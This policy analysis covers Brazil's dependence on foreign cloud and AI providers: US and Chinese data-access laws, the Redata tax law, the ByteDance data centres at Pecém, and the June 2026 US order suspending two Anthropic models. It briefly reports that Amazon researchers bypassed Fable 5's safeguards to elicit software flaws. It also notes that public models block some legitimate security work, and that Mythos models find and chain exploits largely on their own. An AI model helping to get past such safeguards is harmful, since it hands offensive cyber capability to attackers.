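2. They serve the order on the provider in the United States. No Brazilian judge has to approve it.
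3. The provider determines whether the data are in its "possession, custody, or control". If its American staff or its Brazilian subsidiary can retrieve them at the parent's request, they usually are.
4. The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The act gives it a specific right to do so when disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. For other countries it has to rely on more general legal arguments.
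5. If the order stands, the provider copies the data from São Paulo and hands them over. A court can forbid it to tell the customer.

If the customer alone has the encryption key, the provider can hand over only unreadable data. The act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store.

Coutinho (2026), in *Soberania Cognitiva*, an essay for the Brazilian defence site Velho General, argues that the nationality of the data centre's operator triggers the duty to hand over data. This is a useful approximation, but the duty depends on control over the data and exposure to American courts. A Brazilian cloud company with a large business in the United States might therefore also receive an order. An American landlord with no access to the servers would have no data to hand over.

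The act also matters for AI services. If a court clerk in Brasília pastes a sealed case file into an American chatbot and the developer keeps the conversation, the developer controls a copy of the file, even though the court's own servers are in Brazil.

How often this happens to governments is less clear. AWS stated in July 2025 that no request had led it to disclose to the US government any business or government content stored outside the United States since 2020, when it began reporting the figure. The statement covers only AWS and excludes individuals' accounts. In June 2025, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testifying under oath before the French Senate, could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without clear authorisation. The two statements are compatible because American authorities can have the power to obtain data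 without having used it on a particular customer.

Critics worry more about intelligence agencies. As Martins notes, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them request user data with little oversight. Switching a service off takes other powers, such as export controls, because neither that law nor the CLOUD Act provides for it.

### China's intelligence and cybersecurity laws

Chinese suppliers are subject to two laws that took effect in June 2017. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect its secrets. Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law requires "network operators" to give police and state security bodies technical support in protecting national security and investigating crimes. Article 76 defines these operators broadly, as owners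 and administrators of networks and providers of network services.

On the broad reading, a Chinese agency could ask a company's headquarters for data from its servers in Brazil, and the headquarters would order whoever has access to the servers to copy it. Article 7 does not require a judge to approve the request first, and the duty of secrecy could prevent the company from telling the Brazilian customer.

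Whether the laws go that far is disputed. Coutinho points out that Article 7 has no territorial limit, while the Cybersecurity Law expressly applies to activity in China. The argument about servers in Brazil therefore depends almost entirely on Article 7. A caption in the essay contradicts the main text by describing both articles as having no territorial limits.

According to Coutinho, Donald Clarke of George Washington University and Jerome Cohen of New York University dispute the broad reading of Article 7, arguing that it has no enforcement mechanism of its own and does not expressly authorise collecting data abroad. This attribution needs caution, because the essay presents them as Chinese jurists, though both worked at American universities, and its bibliography lists nothing by either. The argument is a reasonable reading of the text, but it offers a customer limited comfort, since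 a company with its headquarters and most of its staff in China has strong reasons to comply with a security agency even where the law is unclear.

Coutinho regards the legal dispute as secondary because Western governments, and increasingly Latin American regulators, already act as if the duty applied abroad. Their conduct gives buyers good reason to be careful with sensitive data, but it doesn't establish what the law requires, since governments can share a mistaken assumption.

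The essay also calls the American and Chinese systems symmetrical. Locating a server in Brazil may not protect it from either government, but the safeguards differ. An American company can contest a CLOUD Act warrant before an independent judge and publish figures on the requests it receives. The difference is smaller for American intelligence requests, which are more secret.

Under both countries' laws, the government gets data through a company that can access it. A ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own disconnected server gives no Chinese company that access, so Article 7 would not help an agency in Beijing read what civil servants type into the model.

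### The government's sovereign cloud

The federal government's main response is its own cloud, which officials call the Government Cloud or "sovereign cloud". The state companies Serpro and Dataprev run it. Marques and Oliveira report plans to build it through contracts with the US companies AWS, Google and Oracle and China's Huawei. According to Martins, who cites the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*, the government announced in early October 2025 that it had begun tests with Microsoft, and 11 federal departments were discussing a move.

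Accounts differ on how much of the technology is Brazilian. According to Martins, public Brazilian companies develop the software and large foreign companies supply the hardware. Marques and Oliveira say the foreign contracts also cover software development. Both accounts could be right if they describe different layers, with Brazilian applications running on a foreign company's cloud platform.

Dataprev's president, Rodrigo Assumpção, said in 2024 that the state would gain distinctly better control over access to its data and over continuity, but that its sovereignty would be relative because it would still use Chinese and American technology and depend on how that technology evolved.

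A foreign supplier's power over a Brazilian system depends on who can operate the machines. If Serpro's employees run imported servers in Serpro's building and the manufacturer has no remote access, the manufacturer has no data to surrender and can only stop supplying updates and spare parts. If the foreign company's engineers administer the system remotely, they may be able to read data or interrupt the service immediately.

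Neither account establishes who holds the encryption keys. A provider that stores both the data and the keys can decrypt the data if a court orders it to. Keeping the keys in a device that only Serpro or Dataprev controls would protect stored files much better, but it would not protect data in use, so the government would also need to know who can inspect the machines while they are running. AWS told Martins that its customers keep full control of their data and that the company cannot access, use or move it without explicit permission. This describes AWS's own service and does not establish how Brazil's sovereign cloud works.

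A dispute over classified information made these details politically important. In early October 2025 GSI, the presidency's security office, published an ordinance that allowed for a technical cooperation agreement with AWS. The two sides had discussed the agreement since 2023, and GSI described it as involving workshops, practical simulations and an exchange of experience. The day before publication, AWS representatives visited GSI for an "immersion activity" on digital sovereignty.

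A few days later GSI issued a directive that, according to Martins, allowed classified data on private companies' clouds if it was stored and processed in Brazil. Earlier policy had prohibited this. André Ramiro, a researcher at Hamburg University and member of a Latin American network on surveillance studies, accepted that GSI was genuinely concerned with how its data was encrypted and where it was held, but called the AWS agreement "naive and fragile", especially under a Trump administration that might use prosecutors against its opponents. Ramiro also thought Brazil had few alternatives, because no other provider came close to Amazon's and Microsoft's infrastructure.

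GSI rejected the criticism. It said that the directive did not allow private companies operating public cloud services, such as AWS, to host classified information, and that the agreement did not involve AWS hosting any government data. It also told Martins that the agreement did not guarantee future contracts.

The disagreement may come from two meanings of "private". In computing, a public cloud is one that many customers share, whoever owns it, and a private cloud serves a single customer. GSI may have meant to allow a dedicated government cloud while excluding AWS's shared service. That would be safer than the critics feared, but a dedicated cloud can still run on foreign equipment under foreign administration.

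### Redata, the tax break for data centres

Some officials are trying to reduce the state's reliance on foreign clouds, but the government is also offering tax breaks that will probably bring more foreign operators to Brazil. The tax breaks, known as Redata, began as a provisional measure of 17 September 2025, reproduced in Sindcont-SP's *Manchete 37 2025* (2025), an accountants' union bulletin. Congress let the measure lapse without a vote. José Guimarães, then the government's leader in the Chamber, reintroduced its content as bill PL 278/2026, which the Chamber approved in February 2026.

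The Senate passed Redata on 1 September with changes only to its wording (Queiroz, 2026, *Senado aprova Redata sem mudanças de mérito e projeto vai à sanção*). Changes of substance would have sent the bill back to the Chamber. Lula signed it on 15 September (Peduzzi, 2026, *Sancionado regime especial para incentivar instalação de datacenters*), and it became Law 15.504.

The law suspends federal taxes on data-centre equipment for five years: import duty, IPI (a tax on manufactured goods), and two contributions, PIS and Cofins. The government expects to forgo about R$5.2 billion in 2026 and R$1 billion in each of the next two years, according to Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026). In return, companies must use renewable or low-emission energy. They must also reserve a share of capacity for the Brazilian market, according to Correio do Povo's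 *Entenda o que muda com a lei que dá incentivos fiscais*. The provisional measure had set that share at 10%, with a lower requirement in the North and Northeast, and had required companies to put 2% of their equipment spending into projects that develop Brazil's digital industry.

At the start of December, companies still could not count on the tax benefits. Congress had left the final rules to the executive, Startupi's *Redata* (2026) noted after the Senate vote. The law didn't specify which energy sources would qualify, and governments and companies were soon lobbying over the list, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Redata aguarda regras sobre energia e importação após sanção de Lula* (2026). On 24 November, a disagreement between ministries over energy sources, mainly natural gas, was still delaying the rules, the same newspaper reported in *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios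 fiscais para data centers* (2026).

The delay is costly for investors because a tax reform taking effect in January 2027 replaces PIS and Cofins with a new tax, leaving Redata less to suspend. Ghirotto, Pupo and Fafá (2026) revealed in *Antes de sanção, MDIC avisou que Redata teria efeitos limitados* that the industry ministry had warned, before Lula signed the law, that the reform would limit the benefits. The R$5.2 billion estimate for 2026 also looks doubtful because the rules are still missing five weeks before the end of the year. Companies have little time to claim most of that sum unless the government lets them do so retroactively.

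Supporters argue that Brazil has to compete for data centres now, because companies will build them somewhere. *A nuvem tem CEP* (Rara and Nóbrega, 2026), an opinion article for the financial site InfoMoney, warned that the greatest risk was now choosing late rather than choosing wrongly. The industrial agency's study gives the argument some support, since it lists high tax and regulatory costs among the reasons for Brazil's weak position. The official estimate may also overstate the net loss, because a company that would have built in Chile without the tax break would never have paid Brazilian tax on the equipment.

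André Fernandes, director of the Law and Technology Research Institute of Recife, considered the provisional measure too weak to build Brazilian technology. Fernandes thought an obligation to invest in research was very little without links to the country's laws on innovation and start-ups. Fernandes also objected to the lower domestic quota in the North and Northeast, which have less computing capacity than the rest of Brazil. A lighter obligation might attract companies to poorer regions, but those regions already offer renewable energy and, in the Northeast, undersea cables, so companies may need less of an incentive than the lower quota provides.

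Even a full 10% quota would give Brazil little additional control. A Brazilian start-up could usefully rent chips under it to train or run a model closer to home, but a foreign operator could still end the contract.

### ByteDance's data centres at Pecém

The largest project in the dispute is at Pecém, a port and industrial complex in the northeastern state of Ceará. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, announced an investment of about R$200 billion there in December 2025, at a ceremony Lula attended. According to Coutinho, Omnia, a data-centre company of the Pátria investment group, is building the complex to ByteDance's specifications, and Casa dos Ventos will supply wind and solar power. ByteDance is the only customer for the first phase.

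That phase provides for 200 megawatts of computing equipment. All four phases together would reach about one gigawatt, comparable to the electricity demand of a medium-sized Brazilian city. Earthworks began on 6 January 2026, and the first unit is due to open in July 2027.

Pecém's tax advantages come from a scheme separate from Redata. The complex is in an export processing zone, where companies that sell abroad receive special tax treatment. In late 2025 a change in federal law extended the definition of exports to digital services supplied remotely from Brazil, so a data centre in Ceará can export by processing data for users in other countries. Coutinho does not show that the project will also use Redata. Redata's R$7.2 billion cost should therefore not be treated as the cost of Pecém, and its domestic quota may not give Brazilian companies any of the computing capacity there.

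The case for the project is local investment, construction work and demand for renewable power. The objection is that Brazil would supply land, electricity and tax benefits while ByteDance kept the models it trained and most of the skills it acquired. Coutinho argues that Brazil is paying for foreign companies to build "the cognitive power of other nations" on its soil.

That objection is about who gains, not about critical dependence. If ByteDance abandoned Pecém, Ceará would lose income and might be left with an expensive empty building, but no Brazilian hospital or ministry would lose a service it used. As long as the centre serves users abroad, Chinese access to Brazilians' data is also a smaller concern than it would be in a cloud for Brazilian customers. The more direct concern is that the centre would use electricity and water that Brazil could have used for something else, possibly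 including its own computing.

### Coutinho's figures and safeguards

Coutinho's essay brought many of these issues together in April 2026, when the Redata bill was before the Senate. Its main cost figure matches the government's, but several other details need correction or qualification.

| Coutinho's figure or claim | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redata would cost R$7.25 billion in three years | Senado Federal gives R$5.2 billion, then about R$1 billion in each of two years | Correct within rounding |
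| The government issued the provisional measure in January 2026 | The official text in Sindcont-SP is dated 17 September 2025 | Wrong by about four months |
| The bill added a 10% domestic quota and a 2% research duty | Martins described both in October 2025 as part of the provisional measure | Not new in the bill |
| Companies must invest 2% of revenue in research | Martins gives 2% of spending on equipment, under the provisional measure | Doubtful |
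| Brazil has about 200 data centres | Senado Federal gives at least 160; Marques and Oliveira counted 163 | Probably high, though counts differ |
| Pecém's first phase, at 200 megawatts, equals Brazil's entire installed capacity | The essay later gives Brazil's capacity as 815 megawatts | Contradictory; on the later figure, about a quarter |
| Foreign companies operate more than R$235 billion of data centres, announced or under construction | The sum of R$200 billion for Pecém and R$35 billion from AWS and Microsoft | Corporate commitments, mostly not yet spent |

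Much of the essay's persuasive force comes from the last figure. About 85% of it is for one project, which a Brazilian investment group's company is building for a Chinese customer. The figure measures investment that companies have promised over many years, whereas the Redata estimate measures tax the government expects to forgo over three years. Comparing them conveys the scale of the sector but doesn't show how much investment the tax break will cause.

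Coutinho proposed three safeguards. The state would hold a "golden share", a share with veto power, in critical data centres that benefit from the tax break. Companies would have to accept an ownership structure that let Brazil protect critical operations. The government would also list strategic data, including military, tax, court and public health records, that could not pass through infrastructure under foreign jurisdiction. The Senate adopted none of these safeguards, since it made no substantive changes to the Chamber's text.

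The golden share follows the example of Embraer, the aircraft manufacturer that Brazil privatised in 1994. The government kept a veto over transfers of control and later had to decide formally on a proposed joint venture with Boeing. That veto covered the company that owned the designs and factories and employed the engineers, whereas the most valuable things in a data centre may belong to the tenant. A veto over the sale of Omnia's buildings would not give Brazil ByteDance's model weights or a right to use its chips.

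The list of strategic data would address foreign access more directly, and it would apply even to buildings that never received a tax break. It would also be hard to carry out. If "foreign jurisdiction" covered only companies that can read or interrupt the data, Serpro and Dataprev could keep using imported machines under their own control. If it covered every foreign manufacturer with a maintenance contract, the government's sovereign cloud might fail the test too.

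## When a foreign government can switch a model off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, and by the end of the evening nobody in Brazil or anywhere else could use them. European politicians complained that Washington could switch off other countries' AI, and Brazilian writers soon made a similar point. This is the simplest argument for reducing Brazil's dependence on hosted models, but the June events support some parts of it much better than others.

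### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Anthropic received the order on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. in Washington (6:21 p.m. in Brasília). According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security without giving details. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic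 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic chose to disable the models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. An account shows an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which establishes whether a student in Boston is Brazilian or American. Buying access through a cloud company did not protect customers. Amazon Web Services, which also hosted the models, confirmed that it had revoked access for all users in all regions, the French AI news site ActuIA reported.

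The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. In its later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but the government had published no technical case that outsiders could compare with the company's tests.

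Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still negotiating their access with the government.

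The company also promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". For foreign customers, the agreement makes a sudden withdrawal somewhat less likely, since officials can raise objections before a launch. It also makes the officials' influence harder to see, because holding back an unreleased model interrupts no one's work and so attracts less protest than withdrawing one already in use. Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

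### The legal basis of the order

The US government has not published the order, so its legal basis is partly guesswork. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the 2018 export control law as the most likely authority because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly issued the order. That law covers "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses.

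Under it, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that the department judges may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The company then breaks the law if it continues without one. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never before used one against all foreigners. If the June order did rest on this power, the government would need to connect a weakness in a chatbot's safeguards to weapons of mass destruction, which it has not done publicly.

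The order also covers foreigners living in the United States because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if the technology never leaves the country. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned that a company could violate such an order indirectly, for example if an internal program sent a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

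it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* gives a different basis, a classification numbered 4E091 from the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025. The two accounts could both be right, since one concerns the law and the other an entry in the regulations made under it. But Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, so relying on a piece of it a year later would be odd. Without the text of the letter, the claim remains unconfirmed.

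The order also came during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon to use them for "any lawful purpose" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the export order by advertising how dangerous its technology was. "Eventually a government takes you at your word," wrote the security researcher Peter Girnus. Others saw the order as further punishment of the company.

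If the government was mainly punishing Anthropic, also buying from OpenAI or Google would have been good protection for a Brazilian customer. If it was applying a general security standard, the same thing could happen to their models. The request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 suggests the concern went beyond one company, although a request to limit a launch is much milder than a ban.

### Earlier controls on models and chips

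The Biden administration's broader diffusion rule would have sorted countries into three groups, with few restrictions for close allies, limits on advanced chips for most other countries, and a near ban for adversaries. Brazil was in the middle group. The rule would also have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world, but it exempted openly published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply, calling it a burden on American innovation.

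The abandoned diffusion rule mainly restricted where chips and weights could go. The June order went further in one respect, because it stopped people from using a model whose weights had not moved. It also did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the result "cartoonish" on X, because the same administration favoured selling advanced chips to China while barring the British from America's best models.

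Controls on chips work more slowly, because installed chips keep running. Two months before the order, Coutinho described American power over AI as overlapping layers, with the CLOUD Act covering data and the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act covering hardware. The latter would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips to China and other adversaries. Brazil is not a target, so the main risk to Brazilian buyers is the precedent it would set. Coutinho saw a gap in the layer for models because the diffusion rule never took effect, but the Commerce Department filled that gap in June with a private letter.

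### Reactions in Brazil

The first Brazilian reports were mostly plain news. *EUA proíbem acesso de estrangeiros a novas IAs da Anthropic* (2026), a news agency story in the Recife newspaper Jornal do Commercio, mentioned national security in its headline and Anthropic's talk of a "misunderstanding" just below it. The left-wing site Brasil 247 based *Governo dos EUA suspende acesso a modelos de IA da Anthropic* (2026) on an account from RT Brasil, part of the Russian state broadcaster, but the article mainly relayed the American company's objections.

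Within days, business and technology writers were treating the order as a warning to customers. On the accounting portal Contábeis, Brunelli (2026), in *Governo dos EUA restringe acesso a modelos avançados de IA*, linked it to companies' dependence on foreign technology. In iMasters' *Quando a IA deixa de ser tecnologia e vira infraestrutura estratégica* (2026), the consultant Cezar Taurion argued that Brazil's debate concentrates on regulating AI and neglects continuous access to it. He was as worried about developers as about governments, because Anthropic had itself restricted some uses of its models for research on competing systems. He did not think Brazil needed a rival to GPT or Claude. He thought the country already had a strategy, including about R$23 billion planned under the PBIA, and that the question was whether it could carry it out.

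The best-known Brazilian version of the off-switch argument appeared on 11 July in Gazeta do Povo, a conservative newspaper based in Curitiba. In *Fronteira invisível do poder*, Degaut and Cademartori (2026) ask readers to imagine that the most advanced AI systems stop working in Brazil because of a decision by foreign officials, without a war or cyberattack. In this scenario, companies halt projects, universities suspend research, hospitals lose diagnostic tools, banks' fraud prevention becomes obsolete and public bodies lose systems they rely on.

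Degaut and Cademartori compare control over AI with Britain's control of the seas in the nineteenth century and call access a weapon that no armoured vehicle can match. Their remedy is "cognitive sovereignty", a country's capacity to keep reliable access to the technologies that produce and amplify intelligence at scale. Coutinho had used the same term in April, in an essay more concerned with who profits from data centres on Brazilian soil. They want to ensure that a decision in a foreign capital cannot stop Brazil overnight from innovating, competing, defending itself and governing, but they do not ask it to make every chip or build the best models alone.

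Their definition is useful because it concerns access, which Brazilians lost in June. Their reading of American policy fits the events less well. They write that Washington manages chips and models like an arsenal, treating trusted allies, tolerated countries and hostile ones differently. That describes the abandoned diffusion rule, but the June order treated British and Chinese officials alike. They also call the suspension indefinite, which it was when Anthropic announced it, but Fable 5 had been back for ten days when the essay appeared.

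On the left, Revista Opera's *A geopolítica da IA e o projeto de dominação dos EUA* (2026), published in November, treats the dependence as domination and calls for public AI infrastructure to break the "digital colonisation" of Brazil by the United States. The June order is weak evidence of a plan against Brazil, since it also shut out America's closest allies and, in practice, Americans. But the two publications agree that a foreign government's power over AI systems can harm a country it wasn't aimed at. They differ over what to do. Reliable access could come from contracts, alliances or several suppliers, whereas the state would have to build and run public infrastructure.

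Brazilian officials spoke publicly much less than these writers. The federal government is not known to have formally protested the order, and the main official comment on restricted models, an interview with a GSI director, was part of the dispute over Project Glasswing. Britain's AI minister, by contrast, spoke publicly about the consequences for defence, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

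Some Brazilian coverage was misleading about who had lost access. When the models returned, Carneiro (2026) reported on the technology site TecMundo, in *EUA autorizam Anthropic a disponibilizar Claude Fable 5 após suspensão*, that the order had restricted them to Americans. The government had demanded this, but Americans could not use the models either until late June, and then only selected organisations could use Mythos 5. The difference matters for judging how easily Washington could do this again.

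### The off-switch argument and its premises

Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Essential functions in Brazil rely on hosted foreign models.
2. A foreign government can stop those models without consulting Brazil.
3. No replacement would be ready in time.
4. Brazil must therefore limit its reliance on them.

The conclusion holds only if all the premises are true of the same function. If a hospital runs an essential system on its own computers, and its press office uses a hosted model it could easily do without, neither is a critical dependence.

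### Whether essential functions rely on hosted models

No Brazilian public service is known to have been interrupted during the suspension. The scenes in Gazeta do Povo are explicitly a thought experiment.

A serious interruption is unlikely because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days. A ministry would hardly have had time to approve, buy and install it, let alone dismiss the people who did the work before. Any service running on 8 June was running without it. The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, which may well be true, but losing access to a new tool does not mean that operations were cancelled.

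The lack of reported failures is still only weak evidence that Brazil is safe. The 2025 federal survey of AI systems does not show which of them depend on a foreign company's model, and newspapers might never report a small failure in one of them. The survey also does not cover systems run by states, municipalities, private hospitals and banks.

The examples in the essay also mix different kinds of AI. Software that flags a suspicious card payment or a shadow on an X-ray is often a small specialised model, which its owner may run without any connection to a frontier developer. A US order about chatbots would leave such a system working. Degaut and Cademartori write that fraud prevention would become obsolete, which is a more plausible danger than its stopping outright. If criminals can use newer models and Brazilian banks cannot, the banks' defences get worse over months. That would be serious,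 but banks would have time to respond, which they would not have if their systems were switched off.

This premise was therefore mostly false for Fable 5 in June 2026. It could become true for other models fairly quickly, for instance if an agency started using a hosted model to sort benefit claims and reassigned the staff who used to sort them.

### Whether a foreign government can act without consulting Brazil

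In June, a foreign government needed only a Friday evening letter to remove a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Brazil had no part in the decision and no right to notice or appeal.

American courts provide some restraint, but they are slow. In August a US court declared the government's separate sanctions against Anthropic illegal and barred the agencies named in the case from enforcing the order to stop using its tools, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Justiça dos EUA declara ilegais as sanções do governo contra a Anthropic* (2026). The sanctions dated from February and March, so a challenge to an export order that took as long would leave a Brazilian customer without the model for about half a year. The customer would also have to rely on the American company to bring the case.

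The harm to Americans was a stronger restraint. Because Anthropic closed the models to everyone, US companies and researchers also lost access to the best tools available. This gave Washington a reason to settle quickly and may partly explain why the suspension was so short. But foreign users had this protection only because there was no reliable way to check nationality. Greenberg Traurig was soon advising companies to work out which of their users were foreign nationals. If developers build good checks, a later order could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access.

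The reopening of Mythos 5 was a small example. Correio do Povo's *Washington reautoriza IA da Anthropic para parceiros nos EUA* reported its conditional release to American "cyber defenders" while foreign partners were still waiting. An order against one country would be even easier to carry out, since a developer can block Brazilian accounts and connections without knowing anyone's citizenship. Some Brazilians would get around the block, but a ministry or bank could not rely on that to run its services.

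Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that using this kind of control may increase American leverage for a while but encourages allies to look for alternatives. That gives Washington a reason for restraint, but only if customers have alternatives.

### Whether a replacement would come in time

In June, most users could switch to another model immediately. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online, and OpenAI and Google kept selling the models they had already released, although OpenAI's newest model was available only to vetted partners. The available models could handle ordinary work such as drafting, translation and most programming, with somewhat worse results on the hardest tasks.

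A large organisation has more to do when a model is suspended. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every program that called the suspended models, including through an alias such as "latest model". Before switching to a substitute, clients would need to check whether it met their data rules, their promises to customers and any legal testing requirements. A different model can also give different answers to the same instructions, so a hospital that had tested how one model summarises patient records would have to repeat those tests or accept summaries it had not checked.

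The replacement in June was nevertheless easy because the order was narrow. The table also covers wider orders. Only the situation in its first row has happened, and the other rows are inferences.

| Scope of a US order | What Brazilian users could still use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two new models, as in June 2026 | Older Claude models and rival American ones | Retesting; weaker results on hard tasks |
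| Every Anthropic model | Models from OpenAI, Google and non-American developers | New contracts and changes to software |
| Every hosted model from American developers | Hosted models from other countries; open-weight models | Finding enough computing power while everyone else looks for it too |
| American cloud services as well | Whatever runs on machines under Brazilian or other non-American control | Moving data and programs, which could take months |

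The wider orders are less likely because the United States would lose far more sales and trust. Anthropic warned that applying the Fable 5 standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. Even then, existing models would have kept running.

The suspension turned out to be short, but on the evening of 12 June neither Anthropic nor its customers knew how long it would last. Managers had to decide whether to wait or start an expensive move to another system, which is hard to do without an end date if a service can be down for a day but not a month. Waiting turned out to be right, which could encourage organisations to wait next time, when it may be the wrong choice.

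### How far Brazil should limit its reliance

The June events do not justify a general retreat from foreign models. A blanket limit would make civil servants and companies use worse tools every day to avoid an interruption that, so far, has lasted 18 days and stopped no known public service. For most uses, modest precautions are a sensible response. The American law firm Steptoe advised its readers not to let anything critical depend on a single tool or model. An organisation could follow this advice by keeping a second model tested, not automatically upgrading important systems to the newest release, and making sure that someone still knows how to do the work by hand. An agency that had kept its software on Opus 4.8 would have had no interruption on 12 June.

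For functions that cannot stop, a second American supplier is not enough, because it is also subject to American law. The risk of a shutoff is a reason to limit reliance on foreign-controlled models for these functions, and to do so before moving them to a hosted model, while the old procedure and its staff still exist. If a tested replacement outside US jurisdiction would take longer to start than the public could wait, the agency should either keep the human procedure or have an open-weight model ready on machines it controls.

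European critics of this dependence disagree about how much more to do to reduce it. Many politicians want Europe to develop its own frontier models faster. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that Europeans had long known of their dependence without feeling it. She prefers smaller, more efficient models and alliances among like-minded countries, and doubts that catching up with the best American systems is worth the cost if they are only a few percentage points ahead. The German politician Sergey Lagodinsky has proposed pooling computing power with middle powers such as Canada and Australia.

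Wachter's approach suits Brazil better than competing to build frontier models, at least as protection against losing access to foreign ones. A reserve model has to keep an essential service at an acceptable standard until access returns or a permanent replacement is ready. For sorting benefit claims or summarising a court file, a model well below the frontier may meet that standard. The approach offers less protection where an attacker is using the best available model, for example against a bank or a government network.

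## Models that Brazil is not allowed to use

Unlike the people who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the Brazilian government never had access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's family of models with the strongest hacking skills. As of September, its requests for access had not succeeded.

Never having had a model causes different problems from losing one, which forces a ministry to replace whatever the model was doing. When a developer gives another country access to a model that a Brazilian ministry never had, none of the ministry's services stop. By Campos Neto's definition, the ministry does not have a critical dependence on that model.

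Exclusion from a model harms Brazil because others can still use it. If American banks use it to find and repair flaws in their systems and Brazilian banks can't, criminals have a reason to look for easier targets in Brazil. The repairs also show attackers where the old flaws were, which is dangerous for anyone who installs them late. Buying from a second developer is a sensible precaution against a cut-off, but it helps here only if that developer gives Brazil access.

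### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it did not plan to release its new model, Mythos Preview, to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder into a system. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

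One of the flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several small flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance. The developers of all three programs had fixed these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

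A model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models therefore block most security work, including some that is legitimate. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview further, limiting it to users the company chose. The first were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

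On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet the company's security requirements and have code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic told IDM, an Australian trade publication, that it would not disclose the organisations or the countries. But the *Financial Times* named 14 of the countries, according to Business Today (2026): Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union. None is in Latin America. The newspaper also named NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as new members.

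Size does not explain Brazil's absence. In August, Central Bank governor Galípolo (2026) said in *Inclusão e cidadania financeira* that 148 million people, about 86% of Brazilian adults, use Pix. An attack that stopped Pix would easily pass the 100 million mark. The Central Bank might have failed the security requirements or never applied, but Brazil has at least one system of the kind that Glasswing was meant to protect.

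### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's competing programme, Daybreak, started in May with a more open approach. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had argued it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI preferred to admit as many legitimate defenders as it could verify.

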